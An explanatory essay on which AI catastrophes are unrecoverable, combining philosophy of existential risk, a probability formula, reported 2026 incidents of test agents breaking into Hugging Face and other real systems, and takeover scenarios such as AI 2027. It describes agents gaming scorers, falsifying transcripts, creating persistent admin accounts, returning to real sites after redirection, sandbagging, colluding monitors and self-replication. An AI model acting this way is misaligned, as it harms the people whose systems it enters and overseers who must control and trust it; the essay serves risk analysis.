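# Which AI catastrophe scenarios are unrecoverable

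## What makes a catastrophe unrecoverable

An artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe is unrecoverable if people have no realistic way to regain control of their future, even over a very long time. Some researchers fear that AI systems will suddenly seize power from people. Others worry more about a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help, a war that AI sets off, a small group that uses AI to rule everyone else, or people slowly handing over so many decisions that they no longer steer events. Any of these could do terrible harm, but humanity could probably regain control after some of them and might not after others.

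The difference matters because societies have made past technologies safer largely by learning from accidents, which works only if they survive the accident and are still in control afterward. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that after a disaster, people work out what failed and find the political will to change it, but that an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to do better next time.

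### Global and existential catastrophes

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm worldwide. Several forecasting studies set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of people within five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. The standard definition comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which describes an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

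*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they leave humanity stuck with. Extinction leaves a world without humans. Unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization. Ord gave Fitch the example of a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors and all their descendants live as foragers. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives but has little or no value, for instance because a totalitarian regime rules the whole planet and nobody can remove it.

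Bostrom's own classification is finer and includes outcomes that would not look like disasters at the time. Progress might level off permanently, far below what technology would eventually allow. Or civilization might develop mature technology but use it in a way that is "irremediably" flawed, meaning that nobody could feasibly correct it later. He also thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild civilization eventually, even after a global nuclear war caused its complete collapse, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why recovery would not happen. It seems fair to require the same explanation for every other kind of catastrophe.

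Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, not the biological species. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, similarly argues that replacing *Homo sapiens* with another kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. So a takeover by AI systems with rich and happy inner lives might not count as an existential catastrophe under either view. It would still be unrecoverable if people could never again direct their own affairs. Recoverability is the easier of the two properties to test, because we can ask whether people could recover without first settling what a good future would contain.

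### What would have to come back

"Recovery" can mean at least three things: that population and wealth return, that institutions such as courts, parliaments, firms and universities return, or that people can again steer their future. From here on, the word has the third meaning.

Population and wealth can recover from a catastrophe more readily than one might expect. As Bostrom points out, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic barely show on a graph of world population over the last century. But population and wealth can recover without humans regaining control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a future in which humans are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilization is heading. Surviving institutions don't guarantee control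 either, because a legislature can keep its formal authority over decisions that it can no longer question or reverse in practice.

People could regain control of their future without rebuilding anything like today's states or industries, so Sienicki and Sienicki do not require a recovery to reproduce them. To steer the future, people need a practical ability to set the important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates, but they do not need to supervise every action of every machine. Their account leaves open how widely people must share that ability. If only a dictator and his circle steer the future, some humans are in control, but it would be odd to say that humanity has recovered.

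### Four questions for every scenario

1. Do enough people survive?
2. Does anything remain that actively resists recovery?
3. Do people keep the means to act: force, production, knowledge and coordination?
4. Does the chance to reverse the outcome shrink with time?

The other three questions matter only if someone survives. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilization began only a few thousand years ago and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Killing everyone would be hard, though, because people live scattered across the planet and depend on infrastructure to very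 different degrees. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that a process that wrecks the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill every survivor. The question asks about "enough" people because a few isolated individuals are a much weaker basis for survival than a population that can sustain itself.

The second question is whether anyone or anything would oppose the recovery. Nobody opposes the people who rebuild a levee after a flood, but a regime with a secret police would resist attempts to remove it. Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. A misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend) could also oppose recovery if it held enough power and had reason to keep it. Bostrom also mentions a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down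 civilization and that nobody can erase from human knowledge. This case fits the question less neatly because there is no single opponent, but someone might destroy civilization again each time people rebuilt it, so the effect on recovery is much the same.

Even a large number of survivors may be unable to recover. They may lack the force to resist an armed opponent, the factories and farms to support themselves, or the knowledge to run them. They may also be unable to coordinate. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society may keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to bring them together where they are needed, for example because communications have failed or nobody trusts emergency instructions. Backups do not help if they depend on the same networks as the systems they back up.

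Even without visible damage, dependence on AI can take away people's means to act. Suppose AI runs a hospital system or an electricity grid, and the operators have the legal right and physical access to switch the AI off. If they have no other way to keep patients alive or the lights on, the switch is of limited use.

The last question is whether the chance of recovery rises or falls over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a world regime has a 1% chance of falling in its first century. If the chance stays at 1% every century, the regime has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 100,000. If the chance instead halves every century, because the rulers keep improving their methods and their subjects keep forgetting how to live without them, the regime has about a 98% chance of never falling. An observer in the first century could not tell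 these cases apart from the 1% figure alone.

Bostrom leans toward the view that the longer the period considered, the less likely humanity is to stay on a plateau or in a cycle of collapse and rebuilding throughout. That seems right if the chance of change stays constant, but much less so if someone is working to reduce that chance. Even if humanity does leave the plateau or cycle, it could do so by going extinct.

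There is no fixed rule for deciding from the four answers whether a catastrophe is recoverable. A disaster that leaves many survivors, no opponent and working farms and libraries is probably recoverable, however many people it kills. A disaster is probably unrecoverable if it leaves people without the means to resist an opponent that keeps getting stronger. Most of the disagreement is about cases between these two.

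### How the probabilities add up

The chance that a catastrophe happens and the chance that nobody can undo it are different quantities, and the second is easy to leave out. The permanent share of a catastrophe is the probability that it is unrecoverable, given that it happens. With it, the total risk of permanent loss is:

**P(permanent loss) = sum over scenarios of [P(catastrophe) × P(unrecoverable, given that catastrophe)] + P(permanent loss without any prior disaster)**

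Sienicki and Sienicki use the same accounting for a single, broadly defined catastrophe. They name three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over events for good. They write Q for the probability of avoiding all three, given the catastrophe, so 1 − Q is the permanent share. The identity follows from the multiplication rule for probabilities and holds whether or not the parts are independent. They stress that it does not provide any numbers.

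Multiplying the chances that humans survive, that civilization survives and that people keep their influence will generally give a wrong estimate of Q, because these outcomes share causes. When the catastrophe is split into scenarios, as in the formula above, an event that fits two of them, such as a war that leads to an AI takeover, must appear under only one, or the sum will include it twice.

The final term covers permanent loss of control without a disaster. People could gradually hand over authority to AI systems and then lose every realistic means of taking it back, without a catastrophe at any particular moment. Omitting the term amounts to assuming that this has zero probability.

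To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that over some period there is a 10% chance of a severe disaster from which humanity nearly always recovers, with a permanent share of 2%. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a disaster with a permanent share of 60%, and that at most one of the two happens. The first disaster contributes 10% × 2% = 0.2% to the risk of permanent loss. The second contributes 1% × 60% = 0.6%, three times as much, although it is only a tenth as likely.

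The table shows what happens to these invented figures under three different improvements.

| Situation | Chance of a catastrophe | Overall permanent share | Total risk of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| Common disaster becomes half as likely | 6% | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| Common disaster stays as likely, but its permanent share falls to 1% | 11% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
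| Rare disaster becomes half as likely | 10.5% | 4.8% | 0.8% |

The world in the second row is safer, with fewer catastrophes and a lower risk of permanent loss. Yet the overall permanent share rises from 7.3% to 11.7%, because most of the disasters that prevention removed were recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point in general terms and conclude that conditional recoverability alone is not enough to judge a safety measure. In the third row, better preparation for the common disaster lowers the total risk by exactly as much as making that disaster half as likely, but it lowers the permanent share instead of raising it.

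These results are sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the common disaster's permanent share were 6% rather than 2%, the two disasters would contribute equally. It is very hard to estimate permanent shares to within a few percentage points, so the ranking of real scenarios could easily be wrong. A low permanent share is also no reason to neglect a disaster that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

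### Why nobody can observe permanence

Except for extinction, a permanent loss is at first indistinguishable from a temporary one. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian takeover of the world with AI's help. Shortly afterward, an observer might think it highly likely that the regime would last forever, but could not know for certain. If the regime were short-lived, the takeover would never have been an existential catastrophe under a definition based only on what actually happens.

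Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, raise the same problem with Bostrom's definition. They imagine a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to avoid it as any other. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. They therefore drop permanence from the definition and count as an existential catastrophe any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, entering the regime is one existential catastrophe, and losing the last hope of escape is a second.

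This solves their puzzle, but it is less helpful for understanding recovery in particular, because a single number doesn't distinguish a way back that is merely unlikely from one that doesn't exist. Asking for a "realistic" way back keeps the focus on recovery, but people will disagree about what is realistic. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of falling is surely unrecoverable in any useful sense, but it is not obvious whether the same is true of a regime with a one-in-ten chance.

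In place of observation, researchers can use two kinds of evidence. The first is an argument about what would prevent people from recovering and why it would keep doing so. The second is measurement up to a given date. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a finding of "no recovery by year T" should be reported only as that, since failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible. They suggest that researchers study narrower quantities, such as how often operators detect a specified dangerous behavior in time, how often intervention then succeeds, and how often essential functions return after a specified disruption. Researchers can measure these in past incidents, but applying the results to more capable AI systems or to a civilization-scale disaster requires further assumptions about what would survive and who could still act.

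## AI agents that escaped their operators' control in 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating a computer itself, for example by running commands, browsing websites and writing files. The agents acted outside anyone's control for a time, but every incident ended and the lasting damage was small, so these losses of control belong at the recoverable end of the scale.

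### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest incident began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. In July 2026, agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review led by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

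Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from initial access on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also copied some private data into public datasets, where outsiders could have saved it before anyone took it down.

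Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before either company knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its systems, and on July 20 it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. It stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, restricted its research machines' access to outside networks and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

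### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

A month earlier, on June 18 (June 19 in Australia), another OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, but the portal held no private data about individuals.

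Nobody noticed the intrusion when it happened. OpenAI discovered it on August 11, almost eight weeks later, while looking for misbehavior by its models, and told the Australian government on September 10. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay between the intrusion and that notification at 84 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

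By then the agent was no longer running. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent deleted data or set up a way to return. The remaining work was to close the security hole and check what else the agent had accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

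On July 30 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during tests dating back to April. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes this to a misconfigured outside test environment that left the models connected to the internet. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes how one model reached a business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, according to a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report. A third broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped without intervention. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which a model had read a user's personal information.

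Testers can stop an agent by ending its run, but this does not restore deleted records or uninstall a package from someone else's computer. They also do not always know when a test has reached real systems. Irregular, a firm that builds such tests, admits in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers invented a company name for a test and only recently discovered that it matched a real domain.

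The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the same kind of problem in its own test. Its *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and needed help from the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

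### Why control came back

OpenAI could stop its agents because the models stayed in its own research environment, although the agents used some outside machines as staging posts. It could end the runs and lock away the models' weights, the files of learned numbers a model needs to run, without anyone else's permission.

The agents' aims were also narrow. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by a Redwood Research investigator who took part in the review, lists other reasons that appeared in the agents' written reasoning, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared credentials. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging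 Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" partly for this reason, calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

Even so, the agents tried to keep the access they had gained. They created lasting administrator accounts and set up a channel for controlling Hugging Face's servers from outside. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gathered access and credentials that might be useful to what they called the "collective".

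An agent with long-term ambitions would probably have acted in much the same way, so the case that these agents had narrow aims rests on what they wrote while reasoning. That evidence is fairly good, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, but it has gaps. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people, and METR could not rule out subtler falsification that it missed. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

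Luck may also have helped. Early on July 12, a large share of the runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR does not know why the runs ended. OpenAI did not notice the attack for another week.

Everyone survived, nothing set out to stop people from repairing the damage, and the companies kept the staff, machines and authority they needed. It is less clear whether the chance to reverse the outcome shrank with time, because the agents kept going while OpenAI was unaware of them. Between July 13 and July 19, they gradually gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in November that they "took control of a large part of OpenAI", which goes further than the company's own account.

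### How long it took to notice

These delays are the best reason not to be reassured by the outcome. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in hours, but OpenAI took nine days from their first command there to work out that the agents were its own. Nine days would have given the agents a long time to establish themselves somewhere else if they had been trying to.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 an alert led staff to the test causing the trouble, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and they revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI was not running the monitoring it now uses, which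 reads a model's written reasoning, on these tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Slow disclosure seems to be common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a list of 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, compiled by the company Manifold Security. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, though companies may have noticed much sooner than they disclosed. But the list includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed and reported, so it leaves out the undetected and unreported ones, which would matter most in judging whether a catastrophe is unrecoverable.

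On October 20, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a set of difficult math problems. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account, explains that the research company Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for the answers to problems that do not exist and told them never to give up. Epoch AI noticed while the agents were still active and set up a channel for them to write to its staff. Early detection did not restore control right away, because when the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognized the substitution and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

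On November 18, OpenAI disclosed a milder case in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that in her personal view the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

### Copies that keep themselves running

Incidents like these would be much harder to reverse if the agents no longer depended on their developer's computers, because the developer could lock down all of its own copies without affecting those running elsewhere. To become independent, an agent would have to copy the model's weights out of the developer's systems, find other machines with enough specialized chips to run them, pay for that computing or steal it, and start new copies as people removed old ones.

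The UK AI Security Institute tests models on parts of this process, which researchers call self-replication. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on simplified tasks in controlled settings rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. The 2026 incidents make that judgment somewhat less reassuring, since agents did complete long chains of steps in real systems and went unnoticed for days or weeks. But the incidents don't show that the agents could have replicated, because breaking into a server is much easier than running a large model on it undisturbed.

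Once there are many copies, removing most of them is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 copies are running and defenders have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others. On average they would miss ten, and their chance of getting every copy would be about 1 in 23,000. The population would grow back if each survivor kept making, on average, more than one working copy before someone removed it, and would die out if that average stayed below one. Copies need scarce and expensive chips, which would hold the average down, as would owners who closely watch what their machines are doing.

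Finding every copy of a model is hard even when a developer is searching only its own systems. By July 23, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with the model family behind the Hugging Face attack. It later found another version in use, which it shut down on July 29.

Agents can also leave behind information that helps later agents, without copying themselves. Fortune (2026) reported a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents turned an outside wiki into a message board for tips on cheating in tests. Any later agent that found such a page could continue from where the others had stopped.

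In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. The agents at Hugging Face were already numerous enough and had some ability to cooperate, but they depended on a single company's machines. Even a swarm without that dependence would need buildings that people own and electricity that people supply, so people could still recover, though it might be extremely expensive.

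### What it would cost to remove them

Governments would first need to identify the threat. *Infinite Potential*, a report by the US research organization RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, about a week later in the game, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Attribution emerged as a key need. OpenAI and Hugging Face also took about a week to link a far smaller attack to its source, even though they were cooperating.

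*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three measures against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. In principle, a government could take any of them alone and at short notice. According to Deep News' summary of the paper, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found none of them reliable and expected each to cause catastrophic collateral damage.

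The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics below. This could knock out power grids across whole regions, along with the water supplies, hospitals and food distribution that depend on them. Shielded computers might survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

A global internet shutdown would destroy less equipment, but it would halt payments, deliveries and much of the communication people would need to organize a response. It would also have to last until people had checked a huge number of machines, since any copy they missed could spread again once the network came back.

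The remaining option is to release specialized AI systems that hunt down the rogue one or compete with it for computing power. If they worked, society could keep its electricity and networks. But these systems would have to operate inside other people's computers on a huge scale, where they could do damage themselves, and their makers might lose control of them too.

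## Sudden takeover by misaligned AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 depended on one company's machines, and most of them were only trying to get a passing score. A takeover would require much more capable systems with larger aims. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes. Under this definition, they could keep that power for a month or forever, though some authors specify the duration in their definitions.

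One of the most detailed takeover scenarios is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which imagines AI development month by month. It branches into two endings, one in which people slow down and stay in control and another in which they keep racing and die. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but they present the scenario as one of many possible futures. In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for one of its milestones, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, by a year and a half. Although a scenario can't show that a takeover is likely, it can show the point after which the people in it could no longer prevent one.

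### How people lose control in one scenario

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, and it ended up with aims such as continuing AI research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. It has almost no concern for what people want. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its own successor.

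An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. The safety team asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. At this stage people can still recover with fairly small losses. They would lose some or all of a two-month lead over DeepCent, a Chinese rival, but they know which system is the problem and whose computers it runs on. However, Agent-4 already handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, which complicates recovery.

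In October someone leaks the safety team's concerns to the press, and the government and the company set up a joint oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The more hopeful ending branches off at this decision, so in the story a couple of votes determine whether humans permanently lose control.

In November Agent-4 completes its successor, Agent-5, and builds it to protect Agent-4 instead of obeying OpenBrain. The systems that monitor Agent-5 are either much weaker than it or colluding with it. China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, but the American president sees no reason to stop while his side is winning. A pause would still have given people time to investigate, but that might not have been enough, because they were relying on monitoring that Agent-5 had largely designed.

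In *AI 2027*, senior officials are consulting Agent-5 for hours a day by December. The scenario suggests that Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at this point, but that people could probably still "pull the plug", so Agent-5 gives useful advice and trades political favors instead. Nobody has died and the economy is booming, but this is described as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

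In 2028 people can still physically stop the AI, because it needs them to build its robot factories. Workers could refuse, or the government could cut the power, but almost nobody in authority wants to stop it. *AI 2027*'s summary describes the government as so captured that it is unlikely to shut the system down. Agent-5 also reaches a secret agreement with DeepCent's AI, and each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. By the end of the year, the factories are producing a million robots a month.

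In 2029 the United States and China make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve everyone but actually serves the aims of the two systems it replaces. By now people know that they would lose a fight. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors.

People in this story lose control about two and a half years before the killing starts. A government that took the threat seriously only after a violent attack would be too late to stop it. So even when the final attack is sudden, the outcome may become unrecoverable much earlier, without any visible disaster.

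Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI, Sable, secretly runs copies of itself outside its developer's control while it is still fairly weak. It gathers money and human helpers, then causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors relying on AI and robots to replace lost workers. Agent-4 gains power by staying where it is and being useful, so for months its developer could have shut it down. Sable's developer loses that option early, when it no longer knows where all the copies are. Both systems need human industry for a time, which people keep running because they don't realize whom they are helping.

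### Why the winner might stay in power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, contrasts a takeover with ordinary technological accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread or to stay where it is. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to stop it, and might plan better than they do.

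The usual explanation for why an AI would seek power, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarizes it, is that power is useful for many different goals. An AI could therefore have a reason to seek power without hating humans. After a takeover, it would have a reason to keep that power, because losing it would make its goals harder to achieve, whatever they are. People who were free to act might shut it down or build a competitor, so it would have a reason to make sure they can't.

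Human dictators have the same reason to cling to power, but they still fall because they grow old, their heirs quarrel, they misjudge their enemies, or their soldiers refuse to shoot. An AI would have fewer of these weaknesses. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, notes that artificial systems need not tire after hours or deteriorate after decades, as brains do, and that they are much easier to edit and copy. Destroying one copy would therefore accomplish little. If copies also served as soldiers and officials, the regime would need far less human loyalty.

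Carlsmith expects that as AI systems get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, they will, other things equal, make fewer mistakes that let people detect and correct them. He adds that people may also get better at detecting bad behavior. That could make a big difference before a takeover, but afterward the AI could decide which tools people were allowed to have.

If people couldn't stop an AI from taking over, it is hard to see how they could overthrow it later. They would have failed while they still had armies, factories, laboratories and other AI systems, and after the takeover they would have much less and the AI would have much more. If the AI continued to improve, their chance of removing it would probably keep falling, as with the hypothetical world regime whose risk of collapse halves every century.

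An AI that doesn't age could still fail in other ways. Self-improvement is risky, because an AI that builds a smarter successor faces the same problem its makers faced. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has to work out how to make Agent-5 share its aims, and it isn't sure which of its drives count as its real goals. If it had failed, its rule might have ended quickly, but the successor would probably have taken over, not humans. People would benefit only if the AI systems broke down or fought each other without killing everyone, and left enough behind for humans to use. That might happen eventually, but it doesn't seem like a realistic way for humanity to recover.

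### What people would have lost

The argument so far assumes that when AI systems gain power, people lose it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that this doesn't follow, because "power" can mean either the ability to do things or control over someone else. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, while other people also benefit from the cure. An AI could similarly gain abilities without taking any from humans.

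Bales distinguishes three losses that people might suffer. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Disenfranchisement is closest to what people would have to reverse to recover, and domination is one reason they might be unable to.

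These losses can occur separately. Bales imagines AI systems taking over most of the galaxy while people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society. People would have almost no say in the direction of civilization as a whole, but they could still manage their own affairs. Whether they had lost control of their future would depend largely on whether they could stop the AI systems from later taking Earth too. Bales suggests that people might do this with weapons destructive enough to make Earth not worth taking.

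Bales also describes how disempowerment could be temporary. An AI has the strongest reason to control people when it is powerful enough to overpower them but still needs their labor or could be threatened by their resistance. He calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". If the AI kept improving, people might eventually be neither useful nor dangerous to it, and it might leave them alone.

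This could happen if the AI's aims were limited in time and scale, like giving advice on a single stock trade. It is much less likely if the AI has what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, such as making as much money as possible with no limit on when or how. An AI like that might take the land and energy people need to live, even if it had no interest in controlling them. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems develop such goals and become vastly more capable than humans, but he finds the existing arguments for both assumptions speculative.

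### When "takeover" already means permanent

The fifth of Carlsmith's six premises is that some power-seeking will grow to the point of "permanently disempowering" more or less all of humanity, and the sixth is that this will be an existential catastrophe. So his argument has no separate step for whether people regain power after losing it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) follows the same structure and also includes permanence in its claim about disempowerment.

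If AI takeover is defined as permanent, a seizure of power that people reverse after five years doesn't count as a takeover, and the permanent share of takeovers is 100%. This definition is fine if everyone remembers it, but it can mislead people who compare forecasts that use different definitions. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI systems have a 10% chance of seizing power and that half of such seizures would be permanent. The forecaster who counts every seizure as a takeover reports a 10% risk, and the one who counts only permanent seizures reports 5%. A reader who applies the 50% permanent share to the second figure will get a 2.5% risk of permanent takeover, half of what both forecasters believe.

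Under this definition, accepting Carlsmith's fifth premise also means accepting three separate claims, that an AI's attempt succeeds, that it spreads far enough to affect nearly everyone, and that nobody reverses it. Someone could easily accept the first and doubt the others.

### Attempts that fail or only partly succeed

Aschenbrenner (2021), an outside reviewer of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, argued in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that correction would be "a lot easier" than the report assumes. He pointed out that the world already contains powerful agents whose aims conflict with other people's, such as China and Amazon, and he thought others kept them in check through competition and social institutions. He accepted that a misaligned AI might do damage on the scale of climate change, but expected people to stop it long before it took over the world.

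He also thought that societies were, if anything, too cautious about new technology. Authorities had suspended a Covid vaccine during the pandemic over extremely rare side effects, so he was sure they would be willing to shut down an AI that was causing havoc. In the case he imagined, people defeat a frightening rogue AI, ban similar systems, and use more limited AI to work out how to build safe systems.

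In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith questioned whether events would go so conveniently. An AI would have to be dangerous enough to frighten the whole world into banning a very profitable industry, but not capable enough to take over. He suspected that few systems would fall in that range. He also argued that societies are not always cautious, citing gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. And he doubted that people would correct every smaller power grab. The world might tolerate an AI that escaped and quietly earned money, as it tolerates other problems.

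Failed takeover attempts may not be typical of the most dangerous ones. A patient AI would wait until it was confident of winning, as Agent-5 does. Early failures would come mostly from systems that misjudged their chances or couldn't wait, perhaps because their developer was about to replace them. These failures would be valuable warnings, and people would be much safer if they used them well. But stopping these attempts wouldn't show that people could stop a more careful one.

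A partial takeover is harder to classify. If AI systems seized some territory and factories but left most of the world under human control, people would at first have the numbers, industry and weapons to recover. How long that remained true would depend on how fast the AI economy grew. *AI 2027* describes a robot economy that could double in about a year without human help, whereas the present human economy takes roughly twenty years. At those rates, an AI economy that started at 1% of the size of the human one would catch up in about seven years, so a truce that looked safe might amount to surrender. If the AI economy doubled only every fifteen years, catching up would take about four centuries.

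### Dependence on human industry

AI systems currently depend on people to make their chips, generate their electricity and maintain their data centers. Aschenbrenner considered this a particularly strong constraint on a takeover. If a misaligned AI began to take over, governments could use their navies to intercept shipments of chips and fire missiles at its data centers. He argued that the AI would need a large share of the world's computing power to win, and that people had no reason to let it have that.

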